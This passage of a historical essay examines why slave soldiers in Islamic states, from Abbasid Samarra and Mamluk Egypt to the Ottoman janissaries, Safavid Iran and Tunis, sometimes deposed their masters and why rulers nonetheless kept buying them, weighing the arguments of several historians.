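Something similar happened in Morocco nearly nine hundred years later. According to the Middle East Forum's summary, the Filali sultans relied heavily on black African slave soldiers, especially in the eighteenth century. Mulay Isma'il, who had built this army, died in 1727 after reigning for fifty-five years. He left many sons and no accepted way to choose a successor among them.

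For the next thirty years the army put his sons on the throne and removed them, and each accession gave it a chance to demand money. One son, Abdallah, lost the throne and regained it several times before he died as sultan in 1757. Like the Turks of Samarra, the soldiers kept choosing from their old master's family. The dynasty outlasted the slave army and still reigns in Morocco.

### Governors who broke away

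Ahmad ibn Tulun benefited from the Samarra crisis. In 866 he led the escort on the deposed caliph al-Musta'in's last journey, though al-Tabari's informants disagree about who killed the caliph. Two years later Ibn Tulun became governor of Egypt. He made himself independent with an army made up largely of slaves, and his family ruled until the Abbasids recovered the province in 905. His father had been a Turkish military slave, but he was not one himself, so Egypt is only a partial example of a slave soldier breaking away.

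The Ghaznavids are a clearer example. Alptigin, a slave general of the Samanids, backed the losing candidate in a succession dispute in 961 and withdrew to Ghazna, in what is now Afghanistan. Sebuktigin, who had been Alptigin's slave, took charge there in 977 and founded the dynasty.

It is hard to blame either breakaway on slavery. A distant general with an army and his own tax revenue could defy a weak government whatever his origins. While Ibn Tulun was taking over Egypt, Ya'qub ibn al-Layth, a free man and a coppersmith by trade, was doing much the same in eastern Iran. Ya'qub overthrew the Tahirids, the caliph's governors there, and then marched on Baghdad, doing the caliph more harm than Ibn Tulun did.

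### Egypt in 1250

The mamluks who ended Ayyubid rule in Egypt seem to have had no plan to abolish the dynasty. Petry relates that in May 1250, after killing Turan Shah, the son of their old master al-Salih, to keep their positions, they considered offering the throne to an Ayyubid prince in Syria. Instead they chose al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, a former slave concubine who had given some of their regiments valuable land. Other units insisted on an Ayyubid, so the officers made one of themselves, Aybak, sultan, married him to Shajar al-Durr and gave him a young Ayyubid prince as a nominal partner. Over several years the prince lost what little importance he had, and the mamluks replaced the dynasty.

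### What the mamluks did with Egypt

The sultanate began very badly. Apart from the Ayyubid partner, four people held the throne in its first ten years, and none of them kept it safely:

- Shajar al-Durr gave way to Aybak, and members of his faction reportedly murdered her in 1257.
- Assassins had killed Aybak a few days earlier, and rumour blamed her, because he was planning to marry a princess from Mosul.
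- Aybak's adolescent son 'Ali reigned in name until 1259, when the officer who really governed, Qutuz, deposed him.
- Qutuz lasted about a year.

That year, Qutuz defended Egypt against the Mongols. They had destroyed the caliphate in Baghdad in 1258 and taken Damascus, and their envoys ordered him to submit and mocked him for having been a slave. He had the envoys executed. The Mongol ruler then withdrew most of his army after the Great Khan died. Qutuz made peace with mamluk officers who had fled from him, led an army of mamluks, Egyptian conscripts and Ayyubid cavalry into Palestine, and defeated the remaining Mongols at 'Ayn Jalut in September 1260.

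Baybars, one of the officers who had won the battle of Ain Jalut, wanted to govern Aleppo. When Sultan Qutuz refused, Baybars and several others killed him on the road to Egypt. The conspirators accepted Baybars as sultan because he had supposedly struck the fatal blow, but they would not swear loyalty until he had recognised their privileges. He reigned for seventeen years, enlarged the mamluk corps, organised the land grants that paid for it and made Egypt and Syria into a single state.

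Like Qutuz, Sultan al-Ashraf Khalil was murdered by his own officers, two years after he captured Acre in 1291 and finished off the Crusader states.

Humphreys's average of between four and five years per reign combines the long reigns of strong sultans with the much shorter ones of their heirs. Baybars reigned for seventeen years, but Qalawun and his allies removed both of Baybars's sons within about two years of their father's death. Qalawun's descendants held the throne for most of the century after he died, but many of them were children or youths whom the leading officers installed and removed. Twelve reigned between 1341 and 1382, when the mamluk Barquq deposed the last of them and took the throne himself.

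Once the mamluks ruled, they had the same problem as the Ayyubids. A sultan could buy and train a new corps, but he could not make it serve his son. He also had to deal with his predecessors' men, who expected to keep their posts, as al-Salih's officers had in 1250.

The Mamluk state was much more stable than its rulers' hold on power. It lasted 267 years, more than three times as long as the Ayyubids had held Egypt, and fell to the Ottomans rather than to its own army. One reason is that its coups changed very little. Rivals for the throne had similar training and wanted to keep the same system of land grants and barracks, with themselves in charge. The army could therefore keep defending the frontier, and officials could keep working, through a series of murders. In ninth-century Iraq, by contrast, the Turkish soldiers fought over the government without running it themselves, and nobody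 took responsibility for raising the money to pay them.

The slave soldiers who took power in 1250 ruled better than those who took it in 861, partly because they had to. The soldiers of 861 still had a caliph to blame when the treasury was empty, while a mamluk sultan had no master to blame.

### Were these failures of slavery?

Most of the quarrels at Samarra could have happened in any army. Free soldiers in Baghdad rioted for their pay in the same years. One of them, 'Abdan of the Shakiriyya, told his interrogators that he was nobody's agent and only wanted his bread. They had him flogged and tied to a bridge, and he died soon afterwards. Rome's Praetorian Guard, also made up of free men, murdered the emperor Pertinax in 193 and sold his throne to the highest bidder.

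The princes were also deeply involved. Al-Muntasir profited from his father's murder and probably knew about it beforehand. Al-Mu'tazz himself ordered al-Musta'in's death. In Morocco and Egypt, the trouble began when a ruler died and the succession was in doubt. Ottoman Janissaries also deposed sultans when a brother or cousin was available to replace them.

All this makes it misleading to describe the takeovers simply as slaves betraying their masters. But the takeovers still count against military slavery, because rulers bought slaves to get soldiers who would not behave like other soldiers. If a slave guard was as ready as a free one to murder its ruler over money and promotion, the ruler had paid for years to buy and train slaves without getting what he wanted.

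Slavery probably also made some of the quarrels more dangerous. Pipes describes how slave soldiers typically began as bodyguards, then moved into the rest of the ruler's household, the army, the government and the provinces. By 861 men like Wasif had great estates and sons to provide for, but everything they owned still depended on the caliph's favour. When al-Mutawakkil threatened his land, Wasif had nowhere else to go and could either submit or get rid of the caliph. Turan Shah's officers were in much the same position.

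Pipes says in a note that his study leaves out slave soldiers who became rulers, along with much of the evidence from the Mamluk sultanate, so it does not settle how much weight these cases deserve. He therefore bases his judgment that military slavery was a successful adaptation more on its purposes and advantages than on its worst results.

In Samarra, Cairo and Morocco, the ruler who had built up the slave army died of natural causes while still in power. Al-Mu'tasim's Turks also served his first heir, al-Wathiq, and did not kill him. Later heirs suffered after inheriting powerful officers whom they had not raised and did not trust. Three cases cannot prove a rule, especially when historians remember them because they ended so badly. But they suggest that the training often made soldiers loyal to the buyer, as he intended, and gave them some respect for his family, without making them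 obey whichever son came next.

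## Where did slave soldiers stay in service, and why?

Pipes writes that slave soldiers often served faithfully for long periods "when judiciously used". The Ottoman Empire is the best case for studying what judicious use involved, because its slave infantry, the janissaries, lasted from the late fourteenth century until 1826. Janissaries helped depose several sultans, but no slave soldier ever took the throne, and the dynasty outlived the corps by almost a century.

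### The Ottoman depositions

On 18 May 1622 the tents of the seventeen-year-old sultan Osman II were about to cross the Bosporus from Istanbul to begin his pilgrimage to Mecca. According to Tezcan's *The Second Ottoman Empire* (2010), most of the jurists and nearly all the soldiers opposed the journey. They suspected that it was a cover for plans that would hurt them, and the sultan was rumoured to be planning to raise a new army in Anatolia and Syria. The next day they put his uncle on the throne, and the following evening Osman's captors strangled him.

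| Year | Sultan removed | Successor | Fate of the old sultan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1622 | Osman II | His uncle, Mustafa I | His captors killed him within a day or so |
| 1623 | Mustafa I | His nephew, Murad IV | He lived in the palace until 1639 |
| 1648 | Ibrahim | His son, Mehmed IV | The new government had him killed within days |
| 1687 | Mehmed IV | His half-brother, Süleyman II | He died in confinement in 1693 |
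| 1703 | Mustafa II | His brother, Ahmed III | He died in confinement the same year |
| 1730 | Ahmed III | His nephew, Mahmud I | He died in confinement in 1736 |
| 1807 | Selim III | His cousin, Mustafa IV | His successor's men killed him in 1808 |
| 1808 | Mustafa IV | His half-brother, Mahmud II | His successor had him killed that November |

The janissaries' part in removing sultans varied. In 1623 ministers and jurists took the lead in removing Mustafa I, whom they thought mentally unfit, and the soldiers went along. The revolt that deposed Selim III in 1807 began among auxiliary troops in the forts on the Bosporus, and the janissaries joined in. In 1808 a provincial magnate, Alemdar Mustafa Pasha, marched on Istanbul to restore Selim. He arrived too late to save Selim, but he removed Mustafa IV.

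The soldiers also wanted legal approval. On 8 November 1687 the leading jurists met in the mosque of Ayasofya to discuss the army's demand that Mehmed IV be deposed. When the grand mufti, the empire's chief jurist, asked for opinions, a senior judge was the first to support the demand. His father had issued the ruling that justified killing Mehmed's father, Ibrahim, and had supervised the execution. In 1703 the judge's son helped depose Mehmed's son.

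Every new sultan in the table belonged to the Ottoman family. The rebels had little reason to look outside it, because a change of sultan could bring them a bonus, new ministers or the end of an unwelcome reform. They also had princes to choose from, because the custom of new sultans killing their brothers lapsed in the early seventeenth century. Afterwards the spare princes usually lived confined to the palace, which made it easier to replace a sultan without replacing the dynasty. Mahmud II became much safer after he had his half-brother killed in November 1808, because no other Ottoman prince was left alive.

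### Mutiny or limited monarchy?

Most twentieth-century historians described these depositions as mutinies and took them as signs of Ottoman decline. Tezcan asks why historians judge similar events in England more favourably. The English beheaded Charles I in 1649 and drove out his son James II in 1688, and historians treat both events as steps towards limited government. The Ottomans killed Ibrahim in 1648 and deposed his son in 1687, and Tezcan argues that they too were limiting royal power. He infers from the rebels' justifications an unwritten understanding of what a sultan was supposed to do, and of when and how his subjects could remove him.

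Several people who knew the empire well thought that the army or the jurists limited the sultan's power. James Porter, British ambassador in Istanbul for fifteen years in the eighteenth century, called its government "a species of limited monarchy" and the army a powerful check on the sultan. Ottoman officials of the time described their government as more republican than those in Vienna and St Petersburg, because the sultan could not propose peace terms without the jurists' agreement. Adolphus Slade, a nineteenth-century British naval officer, compared the janissaries to a chamber of deputies, and the Ottoman writer Namık Kemal called them the nation's "armed consultative assembly".

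Other recent work suggests the same. Ottoman Encounters' *A Second Ottoman Empire* relates Tezcan's book to research by Gürbüzel, who found that Sufi orders took over the religious language that had once justified the sultan's authority and turned it against the court. According to Yaycioglu's *Partners of the Empire* (2016), provincial notables and local communities gained a regular share in government in the eighteenth century.

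Some of Tezcan's witnesses are more reliable than others. Porter wrote while the janissaries were still powerful, and he had nothing obvious to gain by praising them. Slade and Namık Kemal wrote after the janissaries were abolished, when it was easier to be nostalgic about them. Slade disliked the reforms of the sultan who had destroyed them, and Namık Kemal wanted a constitution, so he had good reason to look for an Ottoman precedent.

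The comparison with England is also limited because, as Tezcan acknowledges, the Ottomans had no parliament. Soldiers and jurists who objected to a sultan's policy had no regular meeting at which to vote it down, and their strongest weapon was to replace him. They also sometimes acted only for themselves. By Tezcan's account, the men who stopped Osman's pilgrimage were protecting their interests. A selfish opposition can still restrain a ruler, as English barons sometimes did, but Ottoman taxpayers might have gained little from it.

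Even if Tezcan is right, the sultans did not buy slaves to limit their own power. The outcome he describes may have been good for the empire, but it was at best a tolerable failure for the dynasty's purposes.

Slaves may also have played only a limited part in the later depositions. During the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, the levy of Christian boys was dying out, and more and more Ottoman men of modest means bought their way into the janissary corps, which is partly why observers thought it represented the people. By 1807 most janissaries were free Muslims with local families, and many had trades, so they had the local ties that slave soldiers were supposed to lack.

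The dates fit fairly well, but not perfectly, with the view that the corps was loyal while it consisted of slaves and became dangerous when it no longer did. In 1512, when the janissaries were still mostly levied boys, they backed Selim I against his father, Bayezid II, who had to give up the throne. Depositions also became common just as sultans stopped killing their brothers, which left more princes alive to replace a sultan. This may explain the depositions just as well as the change in recruitment does.

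### Tunisia, Spain and Iran

Slave soldiers served the Aghlabid rulers of Tunisia (800–909) for about a century. The first Aghlabid ruler, Ibrahim ibn al-Aghlab, had trouble with the Arab garrison troops, so he moved to a fortified palace outside the city of Kairouan with a guard of black slaves. His caution proved justified in the 820s, when Arab officers led a revolt that nearly ended the dynasty. The guards were more reliable than the Arabs, but not always loyal. Freedmen in the guard mutinied in 878, and Ibrahim II killed them and bought black slaves to replace them. In 903 palace eunuchs murdered his successor, encouraged by the victim's son. The dynasty fell to an army of Berber tribesmen fighting for the Fatimids.

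In Spain, slave soldiers served the Umayyads for about two hundred years. Al-Hakam I bought guards known as "the Mutes". In 818 his troops crushed a revolt in a suburb of Córdoba and drove the survivors into exile. His descendants relied more on Slavs. After the caliph al-Hakam II died in 976, two Slav palace officers tried to give the throne to his adult brother instead of his young son, Hisham. A free Arab official, Ibn Abi Amir, helped defeat them by having the brother killed. He then took control of the palace, ruled in Hisham's name and brought in large numbers of Berber troops.

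Hisham would probably have been no worse off with the Slavs in charge. Their record worsened after civil war broke out in 1009. Slav commanders joined in installing and deposing caliphs, and some broke away to found small states on the east coast. By then, though, a free minister's family had been running the government for a generation.

Safavid Iran is perhaps the clearest case of slave soldiers protecting a ruler from free ones. Tribal cavalry had brought the Safavids to power, and the tribal chiefs fought for control of the government whenever the shah was weak. In 1579 some of them murdered the mother of the future Shah Abbas. After he came to the throne in 1587, he built up a corps of Georgian, Armenian and Circassian slave soldiers and gave several of them provinces that tribal chiefs had held.

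One of these men, Allahverdi Khan, governed the rich province of Fars, and his son Imam Quli succeeded him there. In 1622 Imam Quli's troops, with the help of English ships, took the island of Hormuz from the Portuguese. About ten years later Abbas's grandson, Shah Safi, had Imam Quli and his sons killed after Imam Quli's brother joined a revolt in the Caucasus. So the corps was not wholly obedient, and a slave's family had inherited a province despite the one-generation rule. But no slave soldier replaced the Safavids, and it was Afghan rebels who took their capital in 1722.

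### The mamluks of Tunis

The beys of Tunis, who officially governed for the Ottoman sultan, relied on mamluks from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth. M'hamed Oualdi has reconstructed their history from the Tunisian archives. In *Serviteurs ou esclaves*, an admiring review of Oualdi's study, Bouquet (2013) warns against equating these men with medieval mamluks. Some had come to Tunis as adults, and they worked in the palace and the provinces as well as in the army. Oualdi prefers to call them servants.

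The Tunisian mamluks were few and lived close to their master, the bey. Corsairs had captured some at sea, and others came from Georgia or Greece. The beys used them to collect taxes, govern districts and deal with Istanbul. The mamluks also bought land and built up followings of their own, so in Oualdi's phrase they "serve and serve themselves". But they depended on the bey for advancement, and they copied palace manners in their own houses. *The Strategic Rationale for Military Slavery* reports the sociologist Max Weber's view that a ruler finds his most devoted troops in his own household. The Tunisian mamluks fit this view better than the thousands of men at Samarra.

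A mamluk could still become too powerful. Mustafa Khaznadar, a mamluk of Greek birth, dominated Tunisia's government under three beys until he fell from power in 1873, by which time the country was bankrupt. His power came close to palace control, although he did not need to threaten the beys with an army.

The arrangement broke down when the slave trade dried up. *Actors and procedures of identification* dates the change to the 1860s. Until then, in Oualdi's account, the beys shaped the mamluks as a group, but afterwards mamluks who headed new institutions played a larger part. By this time only a few dozen mamluks were left. According to Bouquet, some had begun to speak of loyalty to their country instead of to the prince, and the bey began to doubt them. They could now appeal to European consuls, go to Istanbul or renew contact with the places they had come from.

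Oualdi's *A Slave Between Empires* follows one such man, Husayn, a Circassian who was sold in Turkey as a youth and became a general in Tunis. He went into exile when the French took the country and died in Florence, and several governments then fought over his estate. The Asian Review of Books notes in its review that the beys kept their throne until 1957.

### Sanjar and his commanders

The Seljuk sultan Sanjar ruled eastern Iran from 1097, first under a half-brother and then under a full brother, and headed the whole dynasty from 1118 to 1157. His family had depended on slave soldiers (mamluks) for decades. Ayalon thinks mamluks were decisive in the Seljuk victory over the Byzantines at Manzikert in 1071. Historians have often blamed the later decline of Seljuk power on overly powerful commanders (amirs), many of whom were mamluks.

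Tor (2009), in the conference paper *Overweening Amirs*, argues that historians have generalised from the wrong years. Most research on the period after Malikshah's death in 1092 dealt with the war over his succession, which lasted until 1105. Tor examined the following half-century to see whether the sultans could control their great men. Her sources include court chronicles, general histories, local histories of Herat and Bayhaq, and coins, since a governor who stopped acknowledging a sultan could leave the sultan's name off his coins. She concludes that Sanjar restored the sultan's authority and kept his amirs in check until he grew old.

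Tor's test is good because it follows the same ruler over a long period. But free men also held the rank of amir, so she shows how well Sanjar controlled his commanders but not whether the slaves among them were more loyal than the others.

In 1153, when Sanjar was in his late sixties, Ghuzz tribesmen defeated and captured him, and they held him for more than three years. *SANJAR, Aḥmad b. Malekšāh*, Tor's entry in Encyclopaedia Iranica, blames the treachery and quarrelling of his own commanders. After he died, Seljuk sultans remained in the west, but their amirs controlled them until the line ended in 1194. Decades of service to one strong sultan had therefore not made the amirs any more obedient to his relatives.

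### What kept the soldiers in check?

Writers from Nizam al-Mulk to Crone have suggested ways to control slave soldiers. Most of these fit several cases, but few have been tested fairly.

**Regular pay** is the best-supported explanation for why slave soldiers stayed in service. In *Between Sunna and Realpolitik*, a study of medieval ideas of loyalty, Hu (2023) notes that Nizam al-Mulk advised the sultan to pay his troops regularly. Hu also reports the historian Roy Mottahedeh's view that a soldier's loyalty was a form of gratitude for what the ruler gave him. If so, loyalty would not last long once the ruler ran out of money, and at Samarra it did not. But pay removed only one reason to rebel. The men who killed al-Mutawakkil and Osman II feared for their positions, and wages would not have removed that fear.

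A ruler could protect himself from any one group by keeping rival corps. Shah Abbas used Caucasian slaves against the tribes, and the Aghlabids used slaves against the Arab garrisons. Both dynasties lasted for generations. Elsewhere the method failed. At Samarra the rival troops fought one another in the capital, and in Spain the rivalry between Slavs and Berbers helped destroy the caliphate. In 1622 Osman's different corps joined forces against him.

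Timing may explain some of the difference, though this is a guess based on a few cases. A ruler who already had two corps could use each to check the other, but one who tried to add a second gave the first a reason to strike before the new corps was ready. Osman was suspected of planning a new army, and Selim III had created one on European lines before his troops deposed him in 1807. Abbas added a corps and kept his throne, perhaps because the tribes he was challenging were already divided.

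Crone stresses the need for **a capable adult ruler**. Sanjar's reign supports this, since his control weakened as he aged. So does that of Murad IV, who became Ottoman sultan in 1623 at age eleven. In 1632 rebellious soldiers made him hand over his chief minister to be killed. Over the next few years he executed many of the ringleaders, and he was still on the throne when he died in 1640.

The next two Ottoman reigns fit the theory less well. Ibrahim was a grown man when he lost his throne, though by most accounts not a capable one. His son Mehmed IV succeeded him at six and reigned for thirty-nine years, partly because his mother and a series of strong chief ministers governed well for him. The army turned on him when he was forty-five, after a disastrous run of defeats by the Habsburgs and their allies. So a child could keep the throne if someone competent ruled for him, and the foreign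 wars that Crone thinks kept slave armies busy did not protect a sultan who was losing them.

**A dynasty's prestige** seems to have protected the ruling family more than individual rulers. Abbasid caliphs, Moroccan sultans who claimed descent from the Prophet, and Ottoman sultans were repeatedly deposed, but the rebels chose each replacement from the same family. The Ayyubids, who had no comparable claim to be irreplaceable, lost Egypt.

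Prestige is the hardest of the explanations to test, because it is easy to call a dynasty prestigious because it survived and then explain its survival by its prestige. The Fatimid caliphs claimed descent from the Prophet and a sacred right to lead all Muslims, yet Saladin, a free man, abolished their caliphate. In the Ottoman case, a simpler explanation is that rebels could always find another prince who was likely to give them what they wanted. Testing the two explanations against each other would require a case in which the janissaries had no other prince available. The nearest case is the period after November 1808, when they left Mahmud II on the throne, which suggests that prestige counted for something.

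### Could an heir inherit a soldier's loyalty?

Islamic law allowed an heir to inherit his father's rights over a slave or freedman, but Hu reports Mottahedeh's conclusion that a slave soldier's loyalty was a personal tie to his master and did not pass to the next owner with those rights. In *Ethnic Groups, Social Relationships and Dynasty in the Mamluk Sultanate*, Yosef sets out Ayalon's list of "Mamluk principles", which begins with a mamluk's loyalty to his master and continues with his loyalty to that master's other mamluks. Once the master died, only the second loyalty was to people still alive.

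A well-placed servant could nevertheless choose to protect the heir. Süleyman the Magnificent died in September 1566 while his army was besieging a fortress in Hungary. His chief minister, Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, who had entered Ottoman service as a levied Christian boy, hid the death for weeks so that Süleyman's son Selim could reach the army before the soldiers found out. Sokollu remained chief minister under Selim and then under Selim's son. The janissaries, however, blocked Selim's way to the palace when he returned to Istanbul, until he promised them more money.

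Sokollu had personal reasons to want a smooth succession, since Selim was his father-in-law and kept him in office. In Egypt in 1249, al-Salih Ayyub's household also hid the sultan's death until his son Turan Shah could arrive, but Turan Shah then turned on the officers who had waited for him. How the heirs treated their servants may explain the difference between the two cases better than the servants' training does.

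In Tunis, mamluks stayed tied to the ruling family for longer. Beys often freed mamluks who married princesses, and many others gained their freedom when a bey died. But Bouquet notes that freed mamluks still depended on the dynasty. Some had joined the ruling family through marriage, and the rest relied on the next bey for offices and income.

The family of Anushtegin, a Turkish slave of Sanjar's father, Malikshah, shows how gradually such a tie could weaken. Anushtegin received the title of *khwarazmshah*, ruler of Khwarazm, a province south of the Aral Sea, though he seems never to have governed there. His son Muhammad governed it loyally for thirty years. Muhammad's son Atsiz took over in 1127 and campaigned with Sanjar for about a decade. Then he rebelled, submitted and rebelled again, while building what became an independent state. Hu points out that medieval historians disagreed about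 who was to blame. Ibn al-Athir accused Atsiz of betraying both his sultan and Islam, while Juwayni thought that Sanjar's envy and distrust had driven a good vassal to war. By the time Atsiz rebelled, his family had served the Seljuks for three generations, and he had never been a slave himself and had his own province to lose.

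## Why did rulers keep buying slave soldiers after the takeovers?

Rulers kept buying slave soldiers after the murder of al-Mutawakkil, and again after Sanjar's trouble with his commanders three centuries later. Why they kept buying is a separate question from why they began, since the practice could outlast the original reason for it.

Amitai finds nothing in Islam itself that led to military slavery, but he writes that once the practice had taken root among Muslims, it "remained a potent force for a millennium".

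Political scientists call this kind of persistence path dependence. Blaydes (2018) explains in *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* that once a state has started down one track, turning back may be very difficult. The concept describes military slavery well but does not explain why rulers found it so hard to abandon. There are several possible explanations, and each fits some states better than others.

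### Protection now, danger later

A ruler benefited from a slave guard quickly and often died before it became dangerous. Al-Mu'tasim's Turks helped him become caliph in 833. Twenty-eight years later, some of them helped kill his son, who was then caliph. If slave boys needed about thirty years to become influential, as Pipes estimated, a ruler who started buying them in middle age would probably not live to see the danger.

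The delay was sometimes shorter, because the danger came when the master changed. Al-Salih Ayyub became sultan of Egypt in 1240, and by 1250 his mamluks had taken the throne from his family.

A few buyers did not even get that much protection. Mardavij, who founded a dynasty in northern Iran, treated his Turkish slaves with contempt. When their horses disturbed him, he reportedly made the men wear the saddles. Some of them killed him in 935. One of the suspected plotters, Bajkam, soon found work with Ibn Ra'iq, a governor in Iraq, who needed good cavalry and presumably knew what had happened to Mardavij. By 938 Bajkam had ousted Ibn Ra'iq and was running Baghdad.

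An heir surrounded by his father's slave soldiers needed protection from them, and the obvious way to get it was to buy his own, even though heirs suffered most from the practice and had more reason to give it up. Al-Nasir Muhammad, a son of Qalawun, first became sultan of Egypt as a child in 1293. He lost the throne twice while senior officers ran the state, then returned in 1310 and held power until he died in 1341. Mazor (2014) reports that Robert Irwin and Peter Holt believed he had replaced his father's mamluks with his own. Later studies found a more mixed elite, which included refugees from Mongol lands and mamluks' sons, so he did not rely only on buying slaves.

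Al-Nasir paid heavily for loyalty. Levanoni (1995), in *A Turning Point in Mamluk History*, writes that earlier recruits had worked their way up from three dinars a month to ten. Al-Nasir gave new arrivals high pay at once, along with horses, fine clothes and golden sashes, which had marked senior commanders in Qalawun's time. One favourite, Bashtak, held land grants worth as much as those of seventeen middle-ranking commanders. Levanoni argues that such spending left the state unable to cope with the crises of the later fourteenth century. Al-Nasir died in power, and the descendants who followed him were mostly figureheads.

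### Kinsmen had claims of their own

Relatives made dangerous allies because they could claim the throne by right. When Malikshah became Seljuk sultan in 1072, his uncle Qavurt declared that his own claim was better because he was older, and marched against him. Many of the free Turkmen tribesmen, even in Malikshah's own army, sympathised with Qavurt. Malikshah won with the help of slave soldiers and of Arab and Kurdish troops, and Qavurt died soon afterwards.

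Slave soldiers were useful to rulers against rivals with a hereditary claim to power, because a slave could seize power but could not claim to have inherited it. Pipes quotes the sociologist Stanislav Andreski, who thought that Muslim rulers often armed slaves for their "deadly struggle against the magnates". Andreski added that these troops frequently revolted and sometimes took the rulers' places. Slaves were therefore still dangerous, though less so than a relative with a claim by birth.

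Even this advantage largely disappeared in the Mamluk sultanate, where a leading officer of slave origin could hope to become sultan. The rival claims of kinsmen help to explain why the Seljuks and Safavids wanted slaves, but much less about why the Mamluk sultans did, since their slaves could also be rivals.

### Former slaves as buyers

A slave soldier who took the throne usually had no tribe behind him, and his old comrades considered themselves his equals. Levanoni points out that the army, which had served the ruling elite under the Ayyubids, was itself the ruling elite after 1250. A new sultan therefore had to command recent colleagues who had mamluks of their own.

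Baybars organised the army in three parts. The royal mamluks belonged to the sultan and had the highest standing. The commanders, or amirs, kept their own mamluks but had to supply them to the state when needed. The third part was the *halqa*, a less prestigious cavalry force of mostly free men. Under this arrangement, a sultan who stopped buying slaves would have grown weaker than his own officers.

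Rulers kept buying mamluks even after mamluks had killed their masters. In 1361 Yalbugha al-'Umari, a mamluk of Sultan al-Nasir Hasan, overthrew and killed him. Yalbugha then built up a large household of his own mamluks, who killed him in 1366. Levanoni (1994) notes in *The Mamluk Conception of the Sultanate* that men from this household dominated the power struggles of the next two decades. One of them, Barquq, took the throne in 1382 and bought large numbers of Circassians. He knew well what mamluks could do to a master, but his rivals also owned mamluks.

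Rulers in Egypt and among the Ghaznavids, whose founder was a slave soldier, may have kept buying slave soldiers because the men who seized power had been slave soldiers themselves. The Ottomans and Safavids came to power with free followers, so they must have had other reasons.

### Could a mamluk's son take his father's place?

In Ayalon's account, the one-generation rule largely kept soldiers' posts from passing to their sons, which would have left rulers with fewer places for new slaves and a hereditary nobility to deal with. A mamluk's son was born free and Muslim, so he could not become a mamluk. He could join the halqa, but he was not supposed to inherit his father's rank or the land grant that paid for it. These went back to the sultan, who could give them to a newcomer. Unlike a son raised in comfort in Cairo, the newcomer had grown up in the hardship of the steppe and owed his position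 to his master.

Ayalon thought that mamluks had never fully carried out any of their principles, but that even half-kept principles had given their system its "unique might and longevity". He also admitted, in a passage Levanoni quotes, that the sources contain "not the slightest mention" of any intention to make the sultan's office non-hereditary.

In her 1995 book, Levanoni searched the chronicles for amirs who were sons of mamluks. Some periods were longer than others, so the last column below roughly adjusts her totals by dividing them by each period's length.

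| Period | Amirs who were sons of mamluks | Names per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reigns of Baybars and Qalawun (1260–1277 and 1279–1290) | 11 | 0.4 |
| 1290–1310 | 39 | 2 |
| Al-Nasir Muhammad's third reign, 1310–1341 | 93 | 3 |
| 1341–1382 | About 257 | 6 |

Levanoni warns that nobody knows how many royal mamluks served each sultan, which makes it hard to judge how important the mamluks' sons were in each period. Fuller chronicles could also account for part of the rise in their numbers. But the sons gained in rank as well as in number. Seven held the highest rank, commander of a thousand, in al-Nasir Muhammad's third reign, and at least forty-four reached it between 1341 and 1382. One was the three-year-old son of a governor of Aleppo. In a rebellion that began in 1367, a commander promised the throne to Khalil ibn Qawsun, a mamluk's son whose mother was al-Nasir's daughter, and many mamluks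 joined the revolt.

Levanoni concludes that al-Nasir broke a rule that Baybars and Qalawun had kept. Yosef doubts that the rule existed in this form. He argues that custom gave a mamluk's son a claim to his father's allowances, land grants, rank and office, in that order, although people often ignored the claim if the son was a minor. One of Levanoni's own stories fits Yosef's view. Two of Qalawun's leading amirs asked him to give their sons land grants in the halqa. Qalawun refused because the sons were not yet adults and he feared people would say that he gave grants to boys. He objected to their age rather than their birth, although the amirs had asked only for places in the halqa, the lesser corps.

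Yosef's research suggests another reason why Levanoni found so few sons in the early years. Yosef (2012) reports in *Mamluks and Their Relatives in the Period of the Mamluk Sultanate (1250–1517)* that mamluks rarely started families before they were thirty. Many of the young men who took power in 1250 would therefore have had no grown sons until the 1280s, whether or not there was a rule against promoting sons.

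Yosef also lists ten mamluks whose relatives came to join them before 1382. All ten had marriage ties to Qalawun's family. Salar, a Mongol captive, married his daughter to one of Qalawun's grandsons in 1299. His own relatives arrived in 1305 and immediately became amirs. Men like Salar were no longer strangers with no ties except to their master. But they were a small group of favourites, and Yosef thinks most mamluks never had the chance to bring over their families.

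After 1382, when Circassians replaced Turks as the dominant group, sons succeeded their fathers less often. Yosef attributes this to circumstances rather than principle. Circassian mamluks usually had children late, and repeated plagues killed many people, so few mamluks left sons old enough to succeed them. Their own mamluks often took over their positions instead.

Both historians agree that many sons of mamluks held high office in the fourteenth century, yet rulers and amirs kept buying slaves throughout the century. Yalbugha built up his household in the 1360s, when the sons were doing especially well. The one-generation rule may have left more room for new slaves, but demand for them did not depend on it.

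The political scientist Francis Fukuyama gave the rule more importance in a 2011 book on the history of the state. He argued that rulers everywhere struggle to stop officials from favouring their own relatives, and that taking foreign boys from their families was a drastic but effective solution. He thought the system worked until its soldiers managed to pass their positions on to their children. He expected them to try because the rule, in words Blaydes quotes, "worked against the basic imperatives of human biology".

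Egypt fits Fukuyama's argument poorly. The sons of mamluks were strongest before 1382, and the sultanate survived for 135 years after their influence declined. When the Ottomans conquered it in 1517, it was less hereditary than it had been in the fourteenth century. The argument works better for the janissaries, whose sons, along with other free Muslims, gradually replaced levied boys.

### The danger of giving up first

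A ruler who wanted to do without slave soldiers had to survive their reaction. Al-Mutawakkil, Osman II and Selim III all lost their thrones and their lives after alarming their troops. Yalbugha killed al-Nasir Hasan in 1361. Hasan had openly favoured the sons of mamluks over mamluks, according to Levanoni, but Yalbugha also had reason to fear for his own safety.

Foreign rivals made it even harder for a ruler to stop buying slave soldiers. A ruler who voluntarily gave up his mamluks would have weakened himself in the same way the Seljuk sultans had tried to weaken the caliphs. If all the region's rulers had stopped buying slaves together, none would have become weaker relative to the others, but they had no way to enforce such an agreement.

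Some leaders did break up a slave corps. In 1169 Saladin, then chief minister of Egypt, destroyed the Fatimids' black African regiments in street fighting in Cairo. He could do so because he had Kurdish and Turkish troops from Syria. In Morocco, the black army that Mulay Isma'il had created supported a rebellious prince against Sultan Muhammad III in the 1770s. The sultan scattered its regiments among different towns, so they could no longer act together.

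So a ruler could disarm slave soldiers, but only if he had other troops or found a way to divide the corps. Even after disarming them, he might continue the practice, as Saladin and his family did when they bought mamluks of their own.

### Soldiers instead of barons

The economist Eric Chaney suggests that rulers accepted the risks of slave armies because the alternative was to share power. *Separation of Powers and the Medieval Roots of Institutional Divergence* (Chaney 2012) compares Europe with the Islamic Middle East between the ninth and fifteenth centuries to explain the rise of European institutions such as parliaments, juries and city states. In a sentence that Pipes quotes, Chaney writes that Muslim rulers developed slave armies "to avoid a European-like separation of powers", in which other groups hold enough power to check the ruler.

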